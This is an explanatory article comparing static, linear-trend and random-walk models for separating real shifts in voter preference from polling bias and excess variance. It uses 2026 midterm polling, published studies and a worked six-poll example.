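# Static, linear-trend and random-walk models of voter preference for interpreting early election polls

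## Why an early poll can differ from the result

An election poll asks a sample of people how they would vote and uses the answers to estimate how the whole electorate would vote that day. Afterwards, some voters change their minds, undecided voters pick a side, and some people who expected to vote stay at home. *Preference* here means the share of the vote that the whole electorate would give a candidate on a given day. Tierney and Volfovsky (2024), in *Bias and excess variance in election polling*, start from the fact that the electorate reveals its preference only once, in the election itself.

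A poll taken months before an election can miss the result because voters' preferences later changed, because the poll was biased, or because its sample happened to be unusual. Three statistical models divide the gap among these causes differently. The static model treats preference as fixed, the linear-trend model assumes it changes at a constant rate, and the random-walk model assumes it changes randomly from day to day, ending at the election result.

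The US House elections of November 2026 show why it is hard to separate real changes in voter preference from polling error. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,554 adults between July 6 and 12, about 114 days before the vote. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported a modest Democratic edge, which *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed* (Katie Couric Media, 2026) put at 43% to 37% among registered voters. The Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, 8 more than their July lead, according to the near-complete count in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* (Morris, 2026). Some of that difference could be real movement over the summer and autumn. But polls from the last three weeks still had the Democrats only about 9 points ahead, so the other 5 points came from a shift at the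 very end, polling error, or both.

### Shares, errors and the common frame

Polls and results can be compared once both exclude undecided and third-party voters. A candidate's *two-party share* is support for that candidate divided by support for the two main candidates together. In the July poll, the Democrats' share was 43 / (43 + 37), or 53.8%. Their 14-point win corresponds to about 57%. The *observed poll error* is the poll's two-party share minus the share in the election result, or about −3 points for the July poll. The final polls had a share of roughly 54.5%, so their error was about −2.5 points.

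These errors look small beside gaps of 8 and 5 points, mostly because a lead changes twice as much as a share. When one point passes from one candidate to the other, the lead changes by two. Much published work measures errors on the lead, including the reviews by the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. A reader has to halve AAPOR's figures before comparing them with errors on a share.

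Here t is the number of days before the election, so a poll taken eighty days ahead has t = 80 and election day is t = 0. An analyst also has to choose a *cutoff day*, T, and exclude any poll taken more than T days before the election. With T = 21, for example, only polls from the last three weeks count.

All three models then describe a poll in the same way. Suppose that poll i has n_i respondents who name one of the two main candidates, and that a share y_i of them choose candidate A. The models assume

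y_i ~ N( p_i , p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i + τ² )

which means that y_i follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean p_i and with the variance given after the comma. The mean p_i is the share that the poll would produce on average if the pollster could repeat it many times on the same day with the same methods. The variance has two parts. The fraction p_i(1 − p_i)/n_i is the scatter that random sampling alone would cause, and it shrinks as the sample grows. The other part, τ², is the *excess variance*: scatter among polls of one election beyond what random sampling produces.

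This framework dates to 2018, when Shirani-Mehr, Rothschild and colleagues fitted it to 4,221 polls of American state-level races in *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls*. Tierney and Volfovsky kept it to compare models. They add τ² to the sampling variance rather than multiplying that variance by some factor, because multiplication would imply that a poll with an enormous sample has almost no error. Adding τ² sets a minimum error that no sample size can reduce, and experience with large online polls suggests there should be one.

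The models differ only in p_i. In each model, p_i depends on the election result, v, and the *election-day bias*, α. This bias is the error that polls of one election share, as it would appear in a poll taken on election day. A positive α means the polls overstate candidate A. The linear-trend and random-walk models also allow preference to change before the vote.

A rising straight line eventually passes 100%, which a share cannot do, so the linear-trend model usually works with the *logit* of a share s, log(s / (1 − s)), using the natural logarithm. The logit of 50% is 0 and that of 55% is 0.20, so near 50% one percentage point is about 0.04 logits. A percentage point equals more logits near 0% or 100%, and going from 90% to 95% takes about 0.75 logits.

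### Sampling error and the errors a margin leaves out

If 800 people in a poll choose between the two candidates and the true share is 50%, random sampling gives the polled share a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 800 = 0.0003125. The standard deviation is the square root of this, 0.0177, or 1.77 percentage points. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean, so the familiar margin of error is ±1.96 × 1.77, or ±3.5 points.

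The calculation applies more narrowly than its use in the news suggests. AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) notes that the margin is largest for a result of 50%, that pollsters usually quote this maximum, and that it applies only to surveys in which everyone has a known chance of selection. It therefore does not apply to online panels of volunteers. Even for a random sample, the simple formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to respond. Pollsters correct for unequal response by weighting some answers more than others, which adds variance. For the 3,554 people in Pew's July poll, the formula gives ±1.6 points, but Pew stated ±1.9 for its full sample, which amounts to about a third more variance.

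Larger samples help less and less. Going from 1,000 respondents to 2,000 takes only about one point off the margin. And no sample size helps with errors that have nothing to do with sampling, which Shirani-Mehr and colleagues sort into four kinds:

- Frame error: the list from which the pollster draws the sample does not match the people who will vote. A telephone poll misses people without telephones.
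- Nonresponse error: the people who refuse differ politically from those who answer. Supporters of a trailing candidate may be less willing to take part.
- Measurement error: the wording or order of the questions changes the answers.
- Specification error: respondents understand a question differently from the way the pollster meant it.

In election polls, the difficult case of frame error is the *likely-voter screen*, the rule a pollster uses to decide which respondents will vote. Dimock (2026) argues in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that this step will always be imperfect, largely because people are bad at predicting their own behaviour and tend to report what they hope to do.

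There is good evidence that these errors are large. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues compared polls from the final three weeks of campaigns with the results and found a typical (root-mean-square) error of about 3.5 points on the two-party share, roughly twice what most stated margins imply. The polls' 95% intervals contained the result for 88% of state-level presidential polls and only 73% of Senate polls. In *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, Morris examined a larger collection of 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 and found that about 23% missed by more than the theoretical margin, compared with the expected 5%.

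Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the 2018 study, has said that the factor of two summarised the study's data and was a poor general principle for doubling every margin of error. He was agreeing with a commenter on a January 2026 post in the *Survey Statistics* series, who objected that bias cannot be a fixed multiple of the margin of error because the margin shrinks as samples grow and bias does not.

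In the common frame, an error that all polls of a race share goes into α, and an error that differs from poll to poll goes into τ². Averaging twenty polls removes most of the scatter but does not reduce the shared error. AAPOR's *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (2025) gives a sense of how large the shared error can be. Across 611 poll results from the last two weeks, the average absolute error on the lead was 3.3 points, and the average signed error was 2.7 points towards the Democrats. With independent sampling noise alone, about as many polls would have missed in one direction as in the other, and the signed average would have been near zero.

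Whether an error counts as bias (α) or excess variance (τ²) depends partly on how the analyst builds the model. Pollsters have *house effects*, steady leanings that come from their own methods. If a model estimates a separate leaning for each firm, it treats these leanings as bias. Otherwise, the differences between firms add to the excess variance. The three models here are simpler, with a single α and a single τ² for each election.

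### Why the gap does not split by itself

Write θ_t for preference t days before the election. The observed error of a poll taken on that day is then

y_i − v = (θ_t − v) + α + noise

where θ_t − v is the change in preference between the poll and the vote, with its sign reversed. (If A's preference later falls by 3 points, the poll is 3 points too high.) The equation leaves out any change in bias over time, which is itself an assumption.

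Polls taken on the same day share the same preference and the same bias, so they differ only by noise, which averages out with enough polls. Change and bias are harder to separate because only their sum affects the gap between the polls and the result. Suppose that polls thirty days before an election average 54% for a candidate who finishes on 51%. Preference may have been 54% and the polls unbiased, or preference may already have been 51% and the polls 3 points too high. It is also possible that preference was 56%, the polls were 2 points too low, and the candidate lost 5 points in a month. The polls would look the same in all three cases, so a hundred more from that day would establish the 3-point total very precisely but would not show how much of it came from change and how much from bias.

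Polls from other days help somewhat. If the average falls to 52% ten days before the vote and the bias has stayed constant, then preference fell by 2 points in between. As Shirani-Mehr and colleagues note about tracking opinion, a constant bias cancels when one poll is subtracted from another. The last point, from 52% in the polls to 51% in the election, could be bias or movement in the final ten days. The result shows preference only on election day. To use it to estimate preference at the time of the polls, an analyst has to assume something about how far preference could have moved in between, and the three models differ in this assumption.

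Assuming constant bias is no safer. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues included a term that changes linearly over time and interpreted it as changing bias, while Tierney and Volfovsky interpreted the same term as changing preference. The algebra is identical under both interpretations, so no set of published poll shares could show which is right.

An analyst who assumes too little movement in voter preference may get no warning of the mistake. If preference changed and the model doesn't allow for it, the change can only show up in the estimates of α and τ², making the polls look more biased or more scattered than they were. Tierney and Volfovsky add that the estimates can look precise while being wrong in this way, because their stated uncertainty is calculated as if the assumption about preference were true.

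*Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that in Texas the Democratic Senate candidate, James Talarico, led by 2.6 points in a final polling average and by 12.1 in the count a day after the election. The political scientist Costas Panagopoulos had told Stevenson before the vote that late developments and faulty polls can each produce such a gap. The two margins alone cannot show which was responsible, but interviews with individual respondents can help. Morris re-examined the interviews from his own national polls. Respondents who said they would definitely vote favoured the Democrats by 15.2 points in September and October, close to the final margin of 14, although his last published poll put the lead at 12. Their recalled 2024 votes also matched those of the people who turned out. He concluded that the polls had mostly reached the right people but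 that the likely-voter models had selected the wrong respondents from among them.

That is a reasonable case that bias, rather than late change, explains the error, but Morris points out a limitation. If Trump voters who had switched to the Democrats were also less willing to take surveys, his check on recalled votes would not detect this. Keeter (2026), in *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026*, reports that Democratic supporters were generally more willing to answer polls that year, which by itself would have pushed the error the other way.

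Turnout also fits more than one category. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues count a wrong guess about who will vote as frame error, while Tierney and Volfovsky list unexpected turnout decisions, along with changes of mind, among the things that happen between a poll and the vote. Both classifications are reasonable. If a person tells a pollster in July that she will stay home and then votes in November, the pollster may have misclassified her or she may have changed her plans.

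### Judging past polls and forecasting

After an election, v is known, and this framework can be used to assess how good the polls were by estimating α and τ². Before an election, v is unknown, and the same framework can be used to estimate it from the polls.

Forecasting is harder because poll errors cannot be observed before the result is known, so even more polling cannot reveal a bias that all the polls share. *Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) illustrates this by testing a forecasting model for the 2016 presidential election, set fourteen days before the vote. The test shifted the model's *prior* for the shared polling error, meaning the probabilities that the forecaster assigns before seeing the data. The forecast's response depended on the structure of that prior, because the model had no other information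 about the error.

Past polling errors are the obvious source for such a prior, but they can mislead. Polls understated Republicans in the presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024. On October 29, 2026, five days before the midterms, Morris and Marriner (2026) wrote in *Democrats lead in 7 GOP-held Senate seats* that everyone was worried about another such miss. Many pollsters had already adjusted their samples to guard against it (Rothschild, 2026, *Polls missed bigger on the midterms than in 2016*), but the polls then understated the Democrats. In AAPOR's longer record, which begins in the 1930s, polls have underestimated each party about equally often. Each election supplies one value of α, so even estimating the typical size of the bias takes many elections, and its direction in the next one may remain unpredictable.

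### The six-poll example

A small invented data set makes it possible to compare the models by hand. Candidate A finishes on exactly 50% of the two-party vote. Six polls came out during the campaign:

| Days before the election (t) | A's two-party share | Observed poll error |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 55% | +5 points |
| 60 | 54% | +4 points |
| 40 | 51% | +1 point |
| 20 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | 0 |
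| 5 | 50% | 0 |

The six polls show an early lead that faded and then stayed flat. Calculations with these polls take τ as 1 point and, to keep the arithmetic short, ignore sampling variance, as if every poll had a very large sample. Each poll therefore has the same variance, 1 squared point. Real polls are noisier. With 800 respondents, sampling alone would add a standard deviation of 1.77 points.

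## The static model: preference treated as fixed

The static model assumes that preference equals the election result on every day inside the cutoff. A poll can then differ from the result only through bias or noise:

p_i = v + α

Write e_i for the observed error of poll i, which is y_i − v. Under the static model,

e_i ~ N( α , σ_i² )

where σ_i² is the poll's whole variance, the sampling part plus τ². Each observed error is therefore a noisy measurement of the bias itself.

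### Estimating the bias

Suppose first that all n polls have very large samples, so that each has variance τ². The value of α that makes the observed errors most probable is the one with the smallest sum of squared distances, Σ(e_i − α)². The derivative of this sum is −2Σ(e_i − α), and setting it to zero gives

α̂ = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_n) / n

This is the plain average of the observed errors, and its standard error is τ/√n.

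When sample sizes differ, each error gets a weight proportional to 1/σ_i², so larger polls count for more. With τ at 1 point, a poll of 1,600 people has a variance of about 2.6 squared points and a poll of 400 has a variance of about 7.3, so the larger poll gets 2.8 times the weight. The calculation does not use the poll's date, so a poll from day 80 counts as much as one of the same size from day 5. This is why the choice of cutoff matters so much for this model.

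A normal prior for α, with mean μ_α and standard deviation σ_α, pulls the estimate away from the average error, ē, and towards the prior mean. Tierney and Volfovsky give the formula:

estimate of α = w ē + (1 − w) μ_α, where w = (n/τ²) / (n/τ² + 1/σ_α²)

The term n/τ² measures the information in the polls, and 1/σ_α² measures the information in the prior. If the prior is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and τ is 1 point, then a single poll that is 5 points too high gives a w of 0.8 and an estimated bias of 4 points. With six polls, w rises to 0.96 and the prior hardly matters. Tierney and Volfovsky estimate μ_α and σ_α from all the elections in their data together, so the estimated bias in a race with few polls moves towards the average of the others.

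### The six polls under the static model

In the six-poll example, the observed errors are +5, +4, +1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is +1.67 points, which is the estimated bias. With τ at 1 point, the standard error is 1/√6, or 0.41, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.5. An analyst would conclude with some confidence that the polls overstated candidate A, even though the last three polls matched the result exactly.

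The average ignores the dates of the polls. Suppose the order were reversed, so that A polled 50% from day 80 to day 40, then 51%, 54% and finally 55% five days before the vote, but still received 50% of the vote. Most people would suspect that something had gone wrong with the late polls, but the static estimate would again be +1.67, with the same standard error.

The errors are too scattered to support the assumption that τ is 1 point. If the bias were 1.67 and τ were 1, nearly all the errors would lie within 2 points of 1.67, but the first is 3.3 points above it. Scatter this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand such sets of polls. An analyst would normally estimate τ from the data. The six errors have a standard deviation of about 2.25 points, which raises the standard error to 0.92 and widens the interval to between −0.1 and +3.5. The interval now just includes zero,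 but the estimated bias is still +1.67.

Suppose instead that the six polls were perfect and A's support fell from 55% to 50%. The true bias and the true excess variance are then both zero. The errors are entirely due to movement in support, but the static model puts their average into the estimate of α and their variation around that average into τ². The mean squared error of the six polls is (25 + 16 + 1)/6, or 7 squared points, of which 2.78 is the square of the estimated bias and 4.22 is scatter around it. (The estimate of 2.25 for τ is the square root of the total scatter divided by five instead of six, the usual correction when the average is itself an estimate.) The static model therefore counts 40% of the squared movement as bias and 60% as excess variance.

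The inflated τ at least widens the interval, which serves as a warning, but this depends on when the polls took place. If all six had come before a scandal that lowered A's support by 3 points in the last week, they would all have shown about 53%. The static model would give a bias of +3 points with very little scatter, and so a narrow interval. Real campaigns tend to produce a mixture of bias and scatter. In Pennsylvania in 2008, early polls were much better for the Republicans than the result, and Tierney and Volfovsky found that including them raised the static model's estimates of both bias and excess variance.

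### Why analysts use it anyway

Anyone with a list of polls and the official count can reproduce a static estimate with a subtraction and an average. Once the analyst has chosen which polls to include, the calculation doesn't require their dates or an estimate of how preference changed between a handful of surveys. If preference was steady, the estimate is sound, and a more flexible model would mostly add uncertainty. Tierney and Volfovsky, who argue for the random-walk model, accept that constant preference is a valid assumption in many cases.

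The static model seems to fit the end of the 2024 presidential campaign. AAPOR notes that polls had moved only slightly that year through Joe Biden's withdrawal and the assassination attempts against Donald Trump. National polls overstated the Democratic lead by an average of 2.5 points in the last two weeks, 2.3 in the last week and 2.5 in the last three days. If preference had been drifting during those two weeks, the error would probably have grown or shrunk as the vote approached. However, a shift in the final hours would not show up in these figures.

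Polling post-mortems routinely use the static model, usually without naming it. AAPOR's average signed error is the static estimate of α, measured on the lead. The 2024 polls for governor overstated Democratic leads by 3.8 points on average, which corresponds to a bias of 1.9 points on the two-party share. Average absolute errors are harder to interpret because they combine bias and scatter. Stevenson (2026), in *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath*, ranked five polling organisations by the average absolute distance between their final polls and the results in up to six close Senate races. The averages ran from 2.1 points on the lead for New York Times/Siena to 7.15 for Emerson. Taking absolute values stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling, but it hides whether a firm consistently favoured one party. It also treats any change in voters' preferences after a firm's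 last interview as the firm's error, which puts firms that finished early at a disadvantage.

Morris is more careful about what to infer from a miss. By his count, the Democrats' margin in 2026 was 3.5 points better than their polling averages, compared with a typical miss of 2.8 points in either direction since 1998. He objects to treating gaps of a couple of points as polling errors, since noise, undecided voters or late events could easily cause them. But polls by many different pollsters missed in nearly every state, often by more than 5 points, and this convinced him that something systematic had gone wrong. The size of the misses is good evidence for that, but their spread across the states is weaker evidence, because a late national swing to the Democrats would also have moved nearly every state the same way.

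### Reading polls as forecasts

Post-mortems mostly confine themselves to late polls. Walsh, Dolfin and DiNardo (2009), in *Lies, Damn Lies, and Pre-Election Polling*, compared polls from as early as June directly with the result. They collected 1,857 state-level polls from the presidential elections of 2000, 2004 and 2008 and treated each as a forecast of the vote in its state. Their shares leave out undecided voters but keep third-party candidates, so they differ slightly from two-party shares. For each poll they divided the error by the standard deviation that random sampling alone would produce:

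z_i = (y_i − v) / √( v(1 − v)/n_i )

If the polls were random samples of a fixed preference, z would average 0 and have a variance of 1. For the Democratic candidates, z averaged −0.55, meaning the polls understated them by about 1 point, and its variance was 3.20. In the 704 polls from the final two weeks, the understatement was 0.4 points and the variance was 1.89.

Sampling noise does not depend on the date, so something else must explain why the variance fell. Preference may have moved towards its final level, pollsters may have become better at identifying voters, or the late polls may have covered a different mix of states. The static comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. Walsh and colleagues partly accounted for timing by fitting straight lines to the percentiles of z against the number of days left and extending them to election day. The estimated election-day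 median was −0.20 and the tenth percentile was −1.80, compared with 0 and −1.28 under random sampling. These estimates are better evidence of real polling error than the pooled averages, provided the trends are linear.

Their most striking example comes from the national race in 2000. Of 42 last-minute polls, only 3 showed a tie or a lead for Al Gore, who narrowly won the popular vote. If each poll had been equally likely to favour either candidate, the chance of a count this lopsided would have been below one in 200 million. The calculation assumes that the polls were independent and that preference had stopped changing. In a race this close, a late shift of a point or two towards Gore could have left most of the polls showing the wrong leader even if none of them was biased.

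The same difficulty affects Walsh and colleagues' explanation of the errors. They suggest that pollsters may adjust odd-looking samples towards what they already expected. To test this, they used regression to predict each state's 2008 polls from its 2008 and 2004 results. Pure sampling would give coefficients of 1 and 0, and they found 0.51 and 0.36, as if the published polls were roughly half sample and half prior expectation. But if many states still leaned in the summer of 2008 much as they had in 2004, and moved only later, unadjusted polls would show the same pattern. For the 2004 polls the coefficients were 0.89 and 0.03, so pollsters do not seem to make such adjustments routinely.

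Walsh and colleagues also found that the polls had the wrong candidate ahead, or no leader at all, more often than one might expect. Assuming that each state would vote as it had four years earlier gave the wrong winner in 16% of races, while 21% of the polls pointed to the wrong winner. This comparison is biased toward the simple rule because pollsters concentrate on close states. When each race is weighted by its number of polls, the rule is wrong 24% of the time, slightly more often than the polls.

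### A snapshot or a forecast

Pollsters can object that they ask people how they would vote now and do not promise that the answer will hold until November. "Polls are a snapshot, not a forecast," as Tierney and Volfovsky put it, and when preference shifts, even an extremely accurate poll will look biased compared with the result. AAPOR concedes that judging polls by the official returns is a convention that may not match every pollster's intent. It adds that published polls can themselves affect turnout or the candidates' strategies.

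Walsh and colleagues accept that pollsters may intend only to measure current opinion. They reply that nobody can observe current opinion, so no research design could confirm or refute a claim to have measured it, and a poll can be tested only against the election result. They quote Irving Crespi, who argued in a 1988 book on polling accuracy that if polls taken immediately before an election cannot come close to the result, people have little reason to believe polls about anything else. Crespi also valued the result as an objective standard for comparing polling methods.

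The reply is convincing for the polls Crespi had in mind, those taken close to election day, but much less so for a poll taken in June. Preferences can change in the five months before the November election, so the result is not a good check on a June poll, even though there is no other direct check. Polls can also be compared with each other. Two large polls from the same day that disagree by 8 points cannot both be accurate, whatever the election result, although two that agree may share the same bias.

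Even if no one changes their mind, a poll may not match the election result. Walsh and colleagues imagine an electorate in which everyone is certain to vote and has a 51% chance of choosing candidate A. If asked to name one candidate, everyone names A, so A gets 100% in the poll but 51% in the election. To test whether this matters in practice, they ran an experiment during the 2004 campaign in which about 1,200 people stated their chances of voting for each candidate and a similar number answered the usual question. John Kerry received 50.7% in the first group and 49.3% in the second, a difference well within sampling error. But more than three-quarters of the first group were virtually certain that they would vote, and a similar share were certain of their choice, so the experiment had little chance of finding an effect.

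Much of the disagreement is about whether to call the average error bias. The six invented polls were 1.67 points above the result on average, and someone who wants to know how well early polls predict elections needs that number. Calling it bias also assumes that preference did not change. Pollsters can make that assumption easier to defend by interviewing closer to the election. According to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, they used to stop some time before the vote, but after their failure in the 1948 election they kept polling until the day before.

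## The linear-trend model: preference drifting in a straight line

Under the static model, any change in preference ends up in the estimated bias or the estimated scatter. The linear-trend model adds a steady drift, which can absorb some of that change. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues wrote it as

logit(p_i) = logit(v) + α + βt_i

This model adds a slope, β, which is the change in the expected poll, in logits, for each day further back in the campaign. If β is positive, candidate A did better in early polls than in late ones. On election day, t is 0 and the βt term disappears, so α is still the election-day bias. The variance of each poll has the same form as in the other two models.

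A post in the *Survey Statistics* series discusses one of the polls that Shirani-Mehr and colleagues used, a Tennessee poll that ended on October 19, 2012, 18 days before the presidential election. Of its 609 respondents, 63.4% chose the Republican, Mitt Romney, who received 60.4% of the two-party vote. The poll overstated Romney's share by 3 points, or 0.127 on the logit scale, and the model divides that error among α, 18 days' worth of β, and noise. Random sampling alone gives a poll of this size a standard deviation of about 2 points, so noise could easily explain all of the error. Estimating how much each term contributed requires other polls, from Tennessee and elsewhere.

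### Errors measured in logits

The logit keeps the expected share between 0% and 100% however steep the line is. This makes little practical difference in a close race. If a candidate who finished on 50% had been 0.07 points higher for each day before the vote, a line through the raw shares would reach 100% almost two years before the election. The limit matters more in a lopsided race. With a result of 90% and a slope of 0.1 points a day, the line would reach 100% just 100 days before the election. An earlier draft by Shirani-Mehr and colleagues fitted the line to raw shares, which is fairly safe for polls from the last three weeks.

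A drawback of the logit scale is that α no longer has a fixed meaning in percentage points. The logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding α to it multiplies the odds by e^α, which is 1.22 when α = 0.2. If a candidate finishes on 50%, the odds are 1 to 1, and the expected election-day poll has odds of 1.22, which is a share of 55% and an error of 5 points. If a candidate finishes on 80%, the odds go from 4 to 4.89, which is a share of 83% and an error of only 3 points.

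| Election result (v) | Expected election-day poll with α = 0.2 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23.4% | +3.4 points |
| 50% | 55.0% | +5.0 points |
| 80% | 83.0% | +3.0 points |
| 90% | 91.7% | +1.7 points |

For small values of α, the error is roughly α × v(1 − v), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends.

To state an error in points, an analyst has to take the logit of the election result, add α, convert the sum back to a share and subtract the result, so the same α can give a different error for a different result. Tierney and Volfovsky count this against the model because, they argue, it makes the estimates awkward for correcting current polls, before the result is known.

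An analyst who has a value for α can correct a new poll without knowing the election result, by subtracting α from the poll's logit. With α = 0.2, a late poll at 83% becomes 80%, but no single correction in percentage points holds for every race.

Some polling errors are constant on the logit scale. Suppose that A's supporters answer polls at 1.22 times the rate of B's supporters. The odds in the sample are then 1.22 times the odds in the electorate, so α is 0.2 in every race, and the error in points is smaller in lopsided states. Some other errors are constant on neither the logit scale nor the percentage-point scale. If one in twenty of B's supporters tells the pollster that they back A, the error is 2.5 points when A has 50% of the vote and 1 point when A has 80%. Most polls are of close races, where the choice of scale makes little difference.

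### Pooling information across elections

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues had 4,221 polls of 608 races, or about seven polls per race. Each race has its own α, β and τ², and seven polls are too few to estimate three quantities well, particularly if most of the polls come from the same week. The model therefore treats the races as related. Writing r for a race, it assumes

α_r ~ N( μ_α , σ_α² )

β_r ~ N( μ_β , σ_β² )

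τ_r² ~ N⁺( 0 , σ_τ² )

where N⁺ is the positive half of a normal distribution, because a variance cannot be negative. The means and spreads on the right come from all the races for the same office together. This is what statisticians call a hierarchical prior. As in the static model, it pulls the estimates for a race with few polls towards the average race, and here it applies to the slope as well. Two polls from the same day contain no information about a trend, so the model gives that race roughly the average slope.

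The means and spreads also need priors. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues gave most of these priors a standard deviation of 0.2 logits, about 5 points in a close race, so a large bias was possible but not assumed. No simple formula gives the estimates, so they used a simulation method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, to draw plausible values of all the parameters at once.

Pooling also reduces an error in simpler methods, which estimate the bias in a race by subtracting the result from the polling average. The average of a few polls is noisy, and taking absolute values counts noise in either direction as bias. In the earlier draft, Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated polls that were perfect random samples. The subtraction method gave an average absolute bias of 0.5 points, although the true bias was zero. The hierarchical model gave 0.2 points, both in the draft and in the published version.

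### Bias and scatter in the final three weeks

The polls come from state-level races between 1998 and 2014, and all of them ended within three weeks of the vote. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues left out House races, because pollsters cover only a small and unrepresentative selection of them. They measured errors on the Republican's two-party share and fitted the model separately for each office. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues report these results, in percentage points:

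| | Senate | Governor | President, by state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polls | 1,646 | 1,079 | 1,496 |
| Races | 241 | 188 | 179 |
| Root-mean-square error | 3.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| Average absolute bias | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Average absolute bias on election day | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Average standard deviation of a poll | 2.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Standard deviation from random sampling alone | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

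Presidential polls were clearly better than the rest, with scatter only slightly above what sampling would produce. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues suggest that turnout may be easier to predict in presidential elections, or that pollsters put more money into their most visible work.

Averaged over all the races, errors towards Republicans and Democrats nearly cancelled, but polls of the same race tended to miss on the same side. Extra noise in individual polls can't explain this. When Shirani-Mehr and colleagues simulated unbiased polls with twice the variance of random samples, the average for each race was still much closer to the result than the real average was, especially in races for senator and governor.

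Polls of different offices in the same state and year also tended to miss in the same direction. The correlations between their biases were 0.45 for governor and senator, 0.50 for president and senator, and 0.39 for president and governor. Pollsters may have misjudged which party's supporters would turn out, which would skew all of a state's polls in the same direction. A late statewide swing to one party could also have caused this.

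The choice of priors hardly affects the estimates. Widening their standard deviations to about 25 points left every average bias unchanged to one decimal place, and narrowing them to about 1 point lowered only the Senate figure, from 2.1 to 2.0. A different family of priors for the variances raised the standard deviation of a poll to about 3 points but lowered the biases by only 0.1 or 0.2. The form of the model had a somewhat larger effect. In the earlier draft, which fitted a line to raw shares and treated the variance slightly differently, the average bias was 1.8 points for senators, 2.0 for governors and 1.0 for presidents.

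Shirani-Mehr and colleagues say in a footnote that their results are qualitatively similar without the trend term, βt. This is unsurprising, since the typical error barely changed over the final month of these campaigns. Over three weeks and hundreds of races, the linear-trend and static models give much the same average bias. But individual races can change a good deal while the average stays the same, so the similarity may not hold for a particular race or over a longer period.

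### Two readings of the slope

Shirani-Mehr and colleagues interpret the βt term as changing bias, and Tierney and Volfovsky interpret it as changing preference. Two 2023 papers with three authors in common and the same preprint date also describe it differently. *Bias and Variance in Multiparty Election Polls* (Selb, Chen and colleagues) says that it accounts for polls becoming more accurate as the election approaches, and *Electoral predictors of polling errors* (Chen, Körtner and colleagues) says that it accounts for changes in public opinion. Both descriptions could be partly right if pollsters get better at finding likely voters while some of those voters change their minds. β would then be the sum of two slopes that can't be separated using the polls alone.

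The interpretation of βt determines which number an analyst should report as the bias. Shirani-Mehr and colleagues define the bias of an election as the average of p_i − v over its polls, which includes the trend. They also report the bias on election day, which depends on α alone. If βt is a change in preference, only the election-day bias measures polling error. For the final three weeks, the two averages are within 0.1 points of each other, so the interpretation matters little in practice. Over a longer period, the two numbers can have opposite signs.

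### The six polls under the linear-trend model

The six-poll example spans 80 days, and its shares are close enough to 50% for the line to go through the raw shares. In terms of the observed errors, the model becomes

e_i = α + βt_i + noise

Because all six polls have the same variance, ordinary least squares gives the best-fitting line. The average date is t̄ = 35.8 days, and the average error is ē = 1.67 points. The estimates are

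β̂ = Σ(t_i − t̄)(e_i − ē) / Σ(t_i − t̄)² = 321.7 / 4,420.8 = 0.073 points a day

α̂ = ē − β̂t̄ = 1.67 − 2.61 = −0.94 points

So the estimated election-day bias is −0.94. None of the six polls put candidate A below the result, and on average they were 1.67 points too high, yet according to the model the polls understated A. If the slope is a change in preference, then A really had 55.8% eighty days out, when the poll had 55%, and 50.4% five days out, when the poll had 50%. (Fitting the line to logits changes almost nothing. It gives an α of −0.038, which is also −0.94 points.)

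| Days before the election | Observed error | Error on the fitted line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | +5 | +4.9 | +0.1 |
| 60 | +4 | +3.4 | +0.6 |
| 40 | +1 | +2.0 | −1.0 |
| 20 | 0 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

A's lead faded quickly between day 80 and day 40 and then settled at zero. A straight line has to be steep to come near the early polls, so it keeps falling after the real decline stops at day 40. By election day it is almost a point below the result, and this gap appears in the model as bias.

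The arithmetic can be put another way. The least-squares intercept is a weighted sum of the observed errors, with weights that add up to 1:

w_i = (Σt² − t_i Σt) / (nΣt² − (Σt)²)

The weights for the six polls, from earliest to latest, are −0.19, −0.03, 0.13, 0.30, 0.38 and 0.42. A poll's weight is negative if it was taken more than Σt²/Σt days before the vote, which is about 56 days here. The poll on day 80 was 5 points too favourable to A, but it lowers the estimated bias towards A by almost a point.

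Adding the early polls one at a time has the same effect. With only the last three polls, the linear-trend estimate is zero. It falls to −0.30 when the poll from day 40 is added, to −0.88 with the poll from day 60, and to −0.94 with the poll from day 80. Each of these polls was good for A, yet adding it lowers A's estimate. The static estimate rises as the same polls are added, from zero to +0.25, +1.00 and +1.67. Tierney and Volfovsky describe this reversal and found it in real races, including Pennsylvania in 2008.

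A negative weight can be correct. If A's support had fallen at a constant rate from 55% on day 80 to 50% on election day, and perfect polls had recorded it on the same six dates, the static model would have estimated a bias of +2.2 points. The linear-trend model would have fitted all six polls exactly and estimated a bias of zero. To do that, it must use the early polls to work out the slope and then subtract the drift from the later ones.

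Unlike the static model, the linear-trend model also takes the order of the polls into account. Reversing the order of the same six errors leaves the static estimate at +1.67 but changes the linear-trend estimate to +3.9, which better reflects the large errors in the late polls.

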